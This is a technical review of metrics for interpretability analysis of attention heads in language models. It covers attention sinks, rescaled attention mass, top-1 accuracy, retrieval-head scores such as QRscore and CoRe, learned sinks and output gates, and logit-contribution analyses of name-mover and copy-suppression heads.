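*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. In the paper's example, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head changes the residual stream very little unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

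Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Each attention layer blends information from different positions, and after many layers or in long texts the vectors can become too similar. They trained models of about 120 million parameters with different context lengths but the same total amount of text. Sinks were almost absent at a context length of 128 tokens and much more common at longer ones. They also changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through the model without the start token. This test is less convincing, because removing the start token can damage a model in other ways. In one of their small models, which always had that token in training, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56.

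Models of different designs recognise the first position in different ways. In GPT-2, the attention sink there depends on the position encoding and hardly at all on the token. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured an average attention weight of 0.563 on the first token in layers 4 to 11. The average was still 0.561 after they erased the token's embedding, but it fell to 0.017 when they replaced the first position's encoding with the second's.

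Llama models have no such position encodings. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the attention sink in these models to the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output doesn't mix vectors from several tokens, as later outputs do. Averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector, and in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B the average length of the attention output falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at index 64. The next layers amplify this difference into a large vector with a fixed direction, which heads throughout the model can then detect.

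### How common sinks are, and where they sit

Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first token's average weight exceeds 0.3 in texts of 64 tokens. By this measure, 77% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and 99% of those in Llama 3 8B have one. Peng and colleagues used the same threshold and found sinks in 94% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Barbero and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 and found sinks in 46% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. The different thresholds probably explain most of the difference between the two results for Llama-3.1-8B, although the texts differed too.

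These averages run over all query positions, including early ones that can attend to only a few tokens. The first token, for example, always attends to itself with a weight of 1. A researcher who measures attention from the last token before an answer therefore needs the sink's weight at that position, not the model's overall sink rate.

The sink can also move when the input format changes. Llama and Mistral models normally add a start token to every text. When Peng and colleagues removed it, the share of heads with a sink at the first position fell only from 94% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B, because the first ordinary token became the sink instead. In Mistral-7B, the share fell from 87% to 2%. A head's score on the same sentences can therefore depend on whether the researcher's software adds a start token.

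Qwen models don't use a start token, so in a sentence such as "Mary saw John and she", "Mary" is both the referent and the first token. A head that attends to the first token by default could therefore score perfectly on both metrics. Excluding the first token from the analysis also removes the referent. Putting the same few neutral words before every sentence avoids both errors.

### The effect on each metric

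Let *w* be the sink's weight and *r* the referent's share of the attention that goes to all other tokens. The referent's raw mass is then

$$a = (1-w)\,r$$

If the sink's attention weight *w* is 0.57, the average in GPT-2 small, a head that gives all its remaining attention to the referent has a mass of only 0.43. Raw mass therefore depends both on how much the head attends to tokens other than the sink and on how much of that attention goes to the referent. A mass of 0.02 could come from a head that attends almost entirely to the sink or from one that attends strongly to the wrong word.

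Top-1 accuracy falls more abruptly than mean attention mass, because no other token can rank first once the sink has more than half of the attention. If the token that always outranks the referent in toy head R is a sink, R finds the referent in every example even though its top-1 accuracy is zero.

In the table below, head T is active and head S is nearly idle. S has the same attention weights as the earlier head, with 0.97 on a comma and 0.02 on Mary. "Rest" is the total weight on tokens other than the sink and the referent.

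| Head | Sink | Referent | Rest | Rescaled mass | Top-1, all tokens | Top-1, sink excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.90 | miss | hit |
| S | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.67 | miss | hit |
| T | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.67 | hit | hit |

The rescaled mass is the candidate-normalised mass when every token except the sink counts as a candidate. Rescaling corrects the result for R but makes S look as good as T, even though the referent's value vector has only a thirtieth of the weight in S's output that it has in T's.

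### Dropping the sink with and without rescaling

Voita and colleagues excluded default tokens without rescaling the remaining weights. Their translation model attended mostly to the start and end markers of the previous sentence, which they suspected let it avoid using information from that sentence. They defined "useful" attention mass as the sum of the weights on context words, leaving out the two markers and punctuation. The source word "it" had the highest average, 0.376, so more than 60% of its attention still went to the excluded tokens.

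Head S would keep its low mass of 0.02 under this method. But useful mass only measures how much attention reaches words, which doesn't show how much those words help. Voita and colleagues found that their model attended to the context far more when translating short sentences than long ones, yet the translations of short sentences didn't improve correspondingly more.

Rescaling gives a narrower measure, the share of a head's attention outside the sink that goes to the referent. This is useful for heads like the apostrophe head, which are idle most of the time. The result also depends on whether the researcher rescales before or after combining examples. Suppose a head gives the sink 0.10 and the referent 0.09 in one example, and the sink 0.99 and the referent 0.009 in another. The rescaled masses are 0.10 and 0.90, with a mean of 0.50. Summing the weights over both examples before dividing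 gives 0.099/0.91, or 0.11. The first method gives a higher result because it counts the nearly idle example as much as the active one.

Vig and Belinkov guarded against this in 2019 when they computed the entropy of attention. They left out every row with more than 90% of its attention on the first token, then dropped the first token from the remaining rows and rescaled them. They noted that the small remainder in the excluded rows would otherwise have had a disproportionate influence. Their rule would exclude head S. Anyone who uses such a cut-off should report how many examples it removed, since a head that is idle in 95% of them is judged only on the other 5%.

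Top-1 accuracy has no equivalent of the two mass measures, because rescaling doesn't change the order of the tokens. Dropping the sink, even without rescaling, turns S's miss into a hit. Voita and colleagues' agreement scores for pronouns, which also leave out default tokens, therefore don't show how much attention the chosen word received. Useful mass provides that information.

Clark and colleagues report that ignoring the special tokens made little difference to the accuracy of most heads in BERT. This is probably because each test included only words that have the relation in question, such as direct objects, and a specialised head is active for those words. Ignoring the special tokens should matter more for a head that doesn't specialise in the relation, or at query positions where the head is usually idle.

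Each number therefore needs another beside it:

| Reported measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|
| Mass without rescaling | The attention outside the sink, to separate idle heads from heads that attend elsewhere |
| Rescaled mass | The attention outside the sink, and the number of examples left out |
| Top-1 accuracy without the sink | Accuracy with the sink included, and the referent's raw mass |

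The list of excluded tokens also needs a justification. Punctuation often receives attention by default, but the rhyming head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends to a line break as part of its function, and excluding line breaks would hide this. Checking the length of a token's value vector in the head under study is safer than excluding whole classes of tokens.

A token that attracts attention by default may still contribute to the output. In the million-token retrieval model, every document begins with the same word, which receives much of the attention in many heads. Gollapudi and colleagues found that the contribution of these opening words to the layer's output had a norm equal to 21% of the full output's norm with 500 documents and 35% with 10,000.

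### Is a head on the sink inactive?

If attention to the first token meant that a head was doing nothing, a researcher could delete the heads with the strongest sinks without harm. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this along with other signs of inactivity. They used six basic scores:

- the average weight on the first token
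- the entropy of the attention weights
- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of the head's output over all tokens

Each score also had a second version, divided by the average for the head's layer, which made 12 scores in total. The researchers ran 14 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In every forward pass, they set the output of all heads whose score was beyond a chosen threshold to zero. They looked for the largest share of heads they could remove this way while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

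The best score for each model, excluding first-token weight, allowed an average of 12.2% of the heads to be removed, while first-token weight allowed 4.6%.

| Model | First-token weight | Best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |

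Attention-based scores were thus usually not the best. First-token weight ranked first in three of the 14 models, by about one percentage point or less. The average length of the head's output, relative to its layer, ranked first in eight. The comparison of averages somewhat favours the other scores, because it compares the best of eleven, chosen on the same test, with a single score. This advantage can't explain the results for the OLMo-2 models, where relative output length ranked first every time, by 8 to 18 points.

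The gap arises partly because a head can produce a small output without attending to the first token, by spreading its weight over several tokens with short value vectors. First-token weight also varied more between tests than relative output length did. To flag 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold for first-token weight at 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on a test of physical common sense. The thresholds for relative output length were 0.457 and 0.435.

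The opposite error also occurs. Barbero and colleagues found that nearly half of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. Yet when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removed heads in order of first-token weight, accuracy fell by more than 1% once they had removed more than 8.6% of the heads. The two studies used different texts, but the gap suggests that many heads with strong sinks are still needed at the few positions where they are active. A head can also be inactive on one input and active on another. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues selected a new set of heads for each input, so a head they removed for one question may have been essential for another.

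### Learned sinks and output gates

Some newer models don't need an ordinary token as a sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng et al., 2026) distinguishes three designs. Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2 and Qwen3 use plain softmax attention. GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V4 add a learned sink, a number that is included in the softmax but belongs to no token and has no value vector. Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 use an output gate, which multiplies a head's attention output by a number between 0 and 1.

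A learned sink has the same effect as a gate. Let *Z* be the sum of the exponentials of all the real tokens' scores, and *b* the sink's learned score. In their proof, Gollapudi and colleagues divide the top and bottom of the new weight by *Z*:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z+e^{b}} = \frac{e^{s_j}/Z}{1+e^{b}/Z} = \alpha_j \cdot \sigma(\ln Z - b), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *α<sub>j</sub>* is the ordinary softmax weight and *σ* is the sigmoid function. Every weight shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the weights on real tokens now sum to less than one. Fu and colleagues show that a first token with a value vector of zero has the same effect in a plain model. If that token receives weight *w*, the head's output is 1 − *w* times the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors, with their weights rescaled to sum to one,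 so 1 − *w* is the gate.

The row for "Mary saw John and she" shows how this affects the metrics. Without the sink, the exponentials summed to 32.19 and "Mary" had a weight of 0.624. Adding a sink with a score of 4 increases the total by 54.60 to 86.79, which corresponds to a gate of 0.371. The table compares three heads that write the same output, assuming the start token in the plain model has a zero value vector.

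| Design | Total weight on the five words | Weight on "Mary" | Top-1 | Weight of Mary's value vector in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with a start token as the sink | 0.371 | 0.231 | miss | 0.231 |
| Learned sink | 0.371 | 0.231 | hit | 0.231 |
| Output gate of 0.371 | 1 | 0.624 | hit | 0.231 |

The plain head misses because the start token is a candidate for the largest weight, whereas a learned sink is not a token and usually isn't a candidate. The gated head's mass is 2.7 times that of the other two because its gate acts after the softmax. Comparing raw masses between Llama 3 and Qwen3.5 would therefore partly measure the difference in design. To make the designs comparable, a researcher can multiply the masses in a gated model by the gate's value at the query position, leave the masses in the other two unchanged, and exclude the start token when computing top-1 accuracy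 in the plain model.

The three gates respond to different things, however. Qwen's output gate depends only on the residual stream at the query position, while a learned sink's gate depends on the scores of all visible tokens. Gollapudi and colleagues say the sink's gate closes when attention is diffuse. This is true for a fixed number of tokens, but *Z* also grows with the length of the text. If every token has a score of 0 and the sink a score of 4, the gate is 0.65 for 100 tokens and 0.995 for 10,000, although no token stands out in either text. A sink with a fixed score therefore loses its effect as the text grows. This fits a result from Gollapudi and colleagues. When they trained their retrieval model with such a sink, the share of correct answers with 10,000 documents rose only from 0.2% to 2.5%.

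## Which heads each metric selects in searches for retrieval heads

Retrieval heads fetch information from the relevant part of a long text. One search for them used a strict form of top-1 accuracy, and another used mean attention mass. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two searches share only eight of their 32 highest-scoring heads. The metric may not be the only reason for this difference, because the searches also used different texts and measured attention from different positions.

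### Counting copied tokens

In 2023, Greg Kamradt published the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides the answer to a question (the needle) in a long, unrelated text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the test to define retrieval heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They checked by hand that models could not answer the questions from memory. In one of their examples, the needle is that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

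As in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, a head counts as copying a token when its largest attention weight falls on that token in the needle at the step when the model writes it.

If *k* is the needle and *g<sub>h</sub>* the set of its tokens that head *h* copies, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and ten needle positions at each length. They called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. Between 3% and 6% of the heads in their models met this threshold, and between 45% and 73% never copied anything.

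Like mean attention mass, this average can be the same for heads that behave differently. One head may score 0.2 by copying two tokens of a ten-token needle in every test, and another by copying the whole needle in a fifth of the tests. Wu and colleagues therefore also report the activation frequency, the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token. It would be 1 for the first head and 0.2 for the second. In a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, 12 heads had an activation frequency of 1.

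Ablating that model's 20 highest-scoring heads by masking them left it with a score of 63.6 on the needle test, compared with 94.7 after masking 20 random heads. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the attention sink, the first tokens of the text.

### Heads that the copying rule leaves out

The retrieval score is stricter than ordinary top-1 accuracy because the attended token must match the one the model writes. A head that attends to "Paris" while the model writes "France" gets no credit, so Gema and colleagues score heads by their outputs instead. Even a literal copy can get no credit if "Ralph" follows a space in the needle but begins the answer, because the two tokens differ.

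Requiring the largest weight to fall inside the needle excludes any head that gives slightly more weight to a token outside it. Toy head R, with 0.45 on the referent and 0.50 on another token, would score zero even if its output were useful. The token outside the needle can be part of the model's own answer, because *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) defines the largest weight over the whole input and all the tokens generated so far.

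The score also ignores attention before the answer starts. A head that attends to the needle while the model processes the question gets no credit unless it attends to the needle again during the answer. Because the score is divided by the needle's length, needle tokens missing from the answer lower the maximum score for every head. If the answer repeats only six of ten needle tokens, no head can score above 0.6.

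The heads selected by the copying rule also help with other kinds of retrieval. On questions about recent news articles, masking 50 of them in Mistral 7B lowered the F1 score by 9.2 points, and masking 100 lowered it by 23.1. In examples where the model had to paraphrase a sentence, masking these heads made it lose the content. However, the rule cannot find heads that help only with these other kinds of retrieval.

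### Attention mass from the question

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the copying rule. In their set-up the model reads a collection of documents followed by a question *q*. Let *D*\* be the documents that hold the answer. A head's QRscore is the attention from the question's tokens to those documents, averaged over the question's tokens and then over a set *T* of examples:

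$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(q,\,D^*)\in T}\;\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\;\sum_{j \in D^*}\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}$$

This score is a mean attention mass with the relevant documents as the referent and every token of the question as a query position. Computing it requires labels for the relevant documents but no answer from the model. Zhang and colleagues call the highest-scoring heads QRHeads. They found one set using only 70 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that tests whether chat assistants remember long conversations.

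In Llama-3.1-8B, the two scores share eight of their top 32 heads and 32 of their top 64. Random lists of those lengths would share about one and four heads, respectively, so the scores agree to some extent. Sampling noise cannot explain their disagreement, because when Zhang and colleagues computed the QRscore on three separate samples of 128 search questions, any two of the top-64 lists shared at least 51 heads.

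Masking the top 32 QRHeads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the 32 heads with the highest retrieval scores hurt performance much less. This is a strong result for the QRscore because, of the two scores, only the retrieval score was derived from needle tests. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference between the two was clear with 16 heads masked but smaller with 32.

Zhang and colleagues also used the heads to re-rank documents, that is, to sort them by relevance to a question. Each document's score is the attention it receives from the question, averaged over the chosen heads. The table gives results on BEIR, a collection of search tasks, and on LongMemEval. The BEIR figures are nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten, and the LongMemEval figures are the percentage of relevant passages found. Natural Questions is a set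 of real search queries. Each row uses 16 heads, except the row for all heads.

| Heads chosen by | Llama, BEIR | Llama, LongMemEval | Qwen, BEIR | Qwen, LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 37.5 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 57.2 |
| No choice (all heads) | 42.8 | 73.2 | 22.6 | 67.1 |
| Retrieval score on needle tests | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| QRscore on needle tests | 46.8 | 83.4 | 30.9 | 79.7 |
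| QRscore on Natural Questions | 47.5 | 83.9 | 31.9 | 80.2 |
| QRscore on LongMemEval | 47.1 | 85.6 | 32.1 | 83.2 |

Changing the score while keeping needle tests as the data improves the BEIR result by 3.4 points for Llama and 3.5 for Qwen. Replacing the needle tests with Natural Questions then adds only 0.7 points for Llama and 1.0 for Qwen. The data matter more on LongMemEval than on BEIR. Replacing needle tests with LongMemEval questions adds 2.2 points for Llama and 3.5 for Qwen, while changing the score adds 1.9 and 9.0.

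Re-ranking favours the QRscore because it sorts documents by the same quantity the QRscore measures. A head that copies perfectly while the model writes may give the documents little attention during the question, which would make it useless for sorting them. The masking experiment does not have this bias.

### Attention to the wrong documents

A head can put a lot of attention on the right document and still more on a wrong one. The QRscore ignores this, as Tran, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads Improve Attention-Based Re-Ranking*. They propose a score that compares the documents with each other. If *s*<sub>+</sub> is a head's attention mass on the right document and *s<sub>i</sub>* its mass on wrong document *i*, both averaged over the question's tokens, then

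$$S_{\text{CoRe}}(h) = \frac{\exp(s_+/t)}{\exp(s_+/t) + \sum_i \exp(s_i/t)}$$

This is a softmax over documents. The temperature *t* sets how much a given difference in mass affects the result, and it can change which head ranks first. The three hypothetical heads below each attend to one right document and 49 wrong ones.

| Head | Mass on the right document | Mass on wrong documents | CoRe score, *t* = 0.1 | CoRe score, *t* = 0.001 |
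|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.30 | 0.50 on one, 0 on the rest | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| V | 0.20 | 0 on all | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| W | 0.02 | 0.01 on each | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The QRscore would rank U first, although U always attends more to a wrong document than to the right one. The CoRe score ranks V first at the higher temperature, but still puts U ahead of W, which always attends most to the right document. At the lower temperature, a lead of 0.01 gives a score of nearly 1, so the average over many examples is close to top-1 accuracy measured over whole documents. Tran and colleagues tuned the temperature on separate questions and chose 0.001 for Mistral 7B and 0.1 for Llama-3.1 8B. Their method is therefore close to a top-1 metric in Mistral, while in Llama the amount of attention still affects the score.

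The search for CoRe heads used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, each with its correct passage and 49 wrong ones that a search program had ranked highly. QRHeads were selected by QRscore on the same data, and each method kept its top eight heads, so any difference between the methods comes from the score. In re-ranking 60 documents per question on BEIR, the CoRe heads beat the QRHeads by an average of 2.2 points in Mistral and 1.5 in Llama.

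A more detailed comparison for Llama includes Wu and colleagues' heads, which are those with the highest retrieval scores. They averaged 50.0 over 15 datasets, compared with 50.2 for all heads together, 51.3 for QRHeads and 52.1 for CoRe heads. Nearly two thirds of the CoRe heads' 0.8-point lead over QRHeads comes from a single dataset, Quora, where the task is to find duplicates of a question. The CoRe heads scored 82.3 there, all heads together 78.7 and the QRHeads 74.6. On the other 14 datasets, the CoRe heads led the QRHeads by only 0.3 points on average. The objection to the QRscore is sound, but it rarely makes much practical difference in this model.

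Quite different sets of heads can sort documents almost equally well. In Llama, only three of the eight CoRe heads are among the top eight QRHeads, and none are among the top eight by retrieval score. CoRe heads also tend to be in earlier layers than the other two kinds. Tran and colleagues could leave out the last half of each model's layers without making the ranking worse.

### Covering every target or finding the next one

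*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* tests Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on counting records in texts of about 10,000 tokens. A model that gives the number immediately has to take in all *K* records from the position just before the number. For this case, the paper ranks heads by its broad score, the measure *B* from earlier, which is high if a head puts much of its attention on the records and spreads it evenly among them.

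If the model first lists the records in a written chain of reasoning, it needs only one record at a time. The targeted score is then the attention mass on the next record, measured at the position *q<sub>k</sub>* before the model writes item *k*. With *R<sub>k</sub>* as the tokens of that record, the average over a list is

$$T = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{j \in R_k}\alpha_{q_k j}$$

The earlier example had two heads that each put 0.8 of their attention on four records. If the first always spreads that 0.8 evenly over the four, its broad score is 0.8 and its targeted score is 0.2. If the second always puts the whole 0.8 on the next record, its broad score is 0.2 and its targeted score is 0.8.

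To test the selected heads, the researchers set their outputs to zero and compared the result with removing random heads, matched by layer.

| Score | Model | Heads removed | Effect measured | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Qwen | 32 | Change in the count, relative to the true count | 54.5% | 4.0% |
| Broad | Gemma | 6 | Change in the count, relative to the true count | 24.7% | 6.0% |
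| Targeted | Qwen | 128 | Increase in wrong next items | 60 points | 10 points |
| Targeted | Gemma | 6 | Increase in wrong next items | 80 points | 6.7 points |

The results for the broad score come from 100 prompts per model, but those for the targeted score come from only ten list items per model. Even so, the models differ greatly on those ten items. Qwen still wrote the next item correctly in at least nine of ten cases after losing its top 64 heads, and dropped to four only after losing 128. Removing a few of Qwen's heads sometimes made others in later layers attend more to the next record, which may explain why the removals had so little effect. In Gemma, removing a single head, number 5 in layer 30, reduced the number of correct next items from eight to one.

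That head is also one of the six with the highest broad scores in Gemma. It seems to spread its attention over the records when the model is about to give a total, and to pick out one record when the model is writing a list. The two scores can therefore describe what one head does at different query positions, and don't necessarily identify two kinds of head.

### Different needles, same score

A copying rule cannot work if the needle is a picture, because there is no token to copy. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the attention mass from the question to the evidence, in six models that read both text and images. It subtracts the mass that the same evidence receives when the question is "N/A". This removes attention that the evidence gets regardless of the question, but does not restore attention that a head loses to a sink elsewhere.

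Their results show how much the selection of heads depends on the probing data when the metric and query position are fixed. The table compares lists of the top 5% of heads.

| Change in the probing data | Heads that stay on the list |
|---|---|
| New sample of text needles (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 95% |
| New sample of image needles (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 85% |
| Text needle shown as a picture of the same text | 79% |
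| Text needle replaced by an image needle | 51% |
| Text needles, 8,000 tokens of context to 128,000 | 71% |
| Image needles, 8,000 tokens of context to 128,000 | 60% |

The figures are averages over the six models, except in the first two rows. Switching from text to images replaces about half of the heads on the list, as does switching from the retrieval score to the QRscore for the top 64 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. A small overlap between two lists is therefore weak evidence that their metrics measure different things, unless both metrics were computed on the same data.

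Lists of heads that overlap moderately can also be equally important to the model. Li and colleagues used 8,000-token texts to find heads, masked those heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, and tested the model on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. Its accuracy fell to 9.1% for text needles and to zero for images.

Both the retrieval score and the mass score indicate that models largely keep their retrieval heads through further training. Wu and colleagues found correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 between the retrieval scores of base models and their later versions, and almost no correlation between model families. Ranked by mass score, 46 of the 58 top text heads in Qwen3-VL-8B were already top heads in Qwen3-8B, the text-only model.

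### Reading the question or writing the answer

Li and colleagues also found evidence that the query position matters. Masking the selected heads only while the model wrote its answer did much less harm than also masking them while it read the prompt. Some of the retrieval therefore happens before the answer begins, and Wu and colleagues' score does not measure that part. This may also be why masking QRHeads is so damaging, since the QRscore selects heads by what they do during the question.

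A narrower intervention supports using mass as a measure. In 58 selected heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, Li and colleagues blocked only the attention from the question and the answer to the needle. Accuracy fell from 100% to 20.6% for text needles and from 55% to zero for images. Because the intervention left the rest of the heads' work intact, the drop came from cutting the kind of connection that the score measures.

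Masking whole heads gives less conclusive evidence. For image needles, it also reduced accuracy from 55% to zero, but masking 58 random heads from the same layers reduced accuracy to 22.8%. More than half of the drop could therefore come from disturbing those layers, regardless of which heads are masked.

The difference between QRHeads and CoRe heads shows the effect of the metric alone most clearly, because the data and query positions were the same. In Llama, changing the score replaced five of the top eight heads. When the retrieval score and the QRscore are compared on needle tests, only the data stays constant. The QRscore uses a sum instead of the largest weight, drops the copying rule and moves the query position from the answer to the question. Llama's 3.4-point gain on BEIR comes from these changes combined. Measuring attention mass from the answer tokens on the same needle tests,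 or top-1 accuracy from the question tokens, would show how much of the gain comes from the metric.

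## What a head writes from the token it attends to

The retrieval score, the QRscore and the CoRe score rank heads by where they attend, not by what they write. Two heads can give "Mary" the same weight but have opposite effects on the probability that the model outputs "Mary" next.

### The logit contribution

A head's output is a sum over positions, so it splits into one vector for each token in view. The part from position *j* is the attention weight times the transformed value vector. To score a possible next token *y*, the model takes the dot product of the final residual stream with a learned vector *u<sub>y</sub>*, apart from a normalisation step. The dot product of *u<sub>y</sub>* with one part of a head's output is that part's logit contribution:

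$$o_j = \alpha_{qj}\, W_O W_V x_j, \qquad \phi_j = u_y \cdot o_j = \alpha_{qj}\,\left(u_y \cdot W_O W_V x_j\right)$$

The first factor, the attention weight from the query position *q*, lies between 0 and 1. The second is how much the head would change the score of *y* if it gave position *j* all of its attention. This change can be positive or negative and of any size. Mean attention mass and top-1 accuracy depend only on the first factor.

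Four hypothetical heads show the difference. The correct next word is "Mary", and all four attend to "Mary" earlier in the text.

| What the head does | Weight on "Mary" | Second factor | Logit contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the name | 0.60 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Writes something unrelated | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppresses the name | 0.60 | −5 | −3.0 |
| Copies strongly, attends little | 0.15 | 30 | 4.5 |

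The first three heads are identical on both attention metrics, and the fourth looks worst although it does the most for the right answer.

A head can contribute positively to "Mary" without raising that name's score more than a competitor's. If it raises the score of every name by 3, the model is no better at choosing between "Mary" and "John". Researchers studying such choices therefore often subtract the head's contribution to the wrong name from its contribution to the right one.

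### Name movers and negative name movers

Wang and colleagues looked for the heads in GPT-2 small that directly affect the choice of name in the indirect-object task, where the prompt names John twice and Mary once and the correct next word is "Mary". They used path patching, which replaces a head's output only on chosen routes through the model, here the direct route to the logits. The replacement was the head's output on the same sentence with three unrelated names. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer) sharply reduced the lead of the correct name over the wrong one, while patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 increased it.

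The first three heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads and tested whether they copy what they attend to. Over 500 prompts, the correlation between a head's attention to a name and its output in the direction of that name was above 0.81. They also calculated what each head would write if all of its attention were on one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The second factor is therefore reliably positive for these heads, so their attention is a good guide to what they write.

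Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to the correct name but lower its logit, so Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. When they reversed the sign of these heads' OV matrices, the attended name was among the top five tokens in 98% of cases, against 12% for an average head. A negative name mover would score as a success on both metrics because it attends to the right name. The size of its logit contribution would also be misleading without the sign.

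### Copy suppression

A head that consistently lowers the correct answer seems harmful, but the indirect-object task is a narrow sample of what it does. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text. They describe a mechanism with three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
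2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

To test the third step, they calculated how the head changes the output scores when it attends to a single token, and repeated this for every token in the vocabulary. In 84.7% of cases, the attended token was among the ten whose scores fell most. To test the second step, they gave the head a query that represented the prediction of one token and compared the attention scores of all possible tokens. The predicted token had the highest attention score in 95.7% of cases. Both tests used idealised inputs. In real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time.

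McDougall and colleagues then deleted everything the head does except these two functions, and compared the result with removing the head's direct effect on the output. The reduced head kept 76.9% of the original effect, measured by the change in the model's predicted probabilities. They also found that GPT-2 small is slightly overconfident with the head and slightly underconfident without its direct effect. It is an open question whether such heads form because they correct overconfidence or because they suppress naive copying.

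Head 10.7 attends more to "Mary" when the name movers have already raised the score of "Mary". A high top-1 accuracy therefore doesn't show that the head itself finds the referent, because earlier heads have largely identified it already and head 10.7's attention depends partly on their output.

A head can suppress tokens without depending on an earlier head. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small model in which two heads attend to the same tokens, one copying them and the other suppressing them. The heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head cannot respond to the copying head's output. It slightly adjusts what the copying head writes.

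### A useful head that attends to the wrong name

A head can also help the correct answer by attending to the wrong one. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the indirect-object task in three Pythia models, a family of open models with published snapshots from training. In each fully trained model, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average and picked the head whose replacement most reduced the correct name's lead. All three heads attend to the second mention of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and lower its score.

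| Model | Attention to the repeated name | Head's output in that name's direction | Loss of lead when replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.934 | −6.22 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.336 | −2.10 | 1.76 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.527 | −7.27 | 1.59 |

With the correct name as the referent, the head in the smallest model would have a mean attention mass of at most 0.066, so its top-1 accuracy would be at most about 13% by the bound relating the two metrics. A search for heads that attend to the correct name would rank it near the bottom, although no other single head in that model matters more by this test.

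The head in the 1B model attends to the repeated name less than the head in the 160M model does, but its output against that name is larger. Even so, replacing it reduces the model's performance less. This may be partly because the models normalise the residual stream differently before computing logits, so projections from different models aren't on the same scale.

Dahiya and Blondin also tracked the heads through training. Early on, all three models went through a phase in which they preferred the repeated name. The head in the 160M model learned where to attend well before its write reached full strength. At the low point of that phase, it gave the repeated name less than 1% of its attention and had almost no effect on the name's score. A thousand training steps later, its attention to the name had risen to 0.849, but its output against the name had reached only −1.34, about a fifth of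 the final value.

### Scoring retrieval heads by what they write

Gema and colleagues tested the copying rule for retrieval heads on NoLiMa, a version of the needle test in which the answer doesn't appear in the needle and the model has to infer it from the needle's meaning. The best head's average retrieval score was 0.97 on ordinary needles and 0.03 on NoLiMa.

Their own method, Logit-Contribution Scoring or LOCOS, scores heads by their contribution to the correct answer. An illustration in the paper has two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is the name Yuki:

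| Head | Weight on "Eiffel Tower" | Contribution to "Yuki" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | about 0 |
| B | 0.08 | 1.3 |

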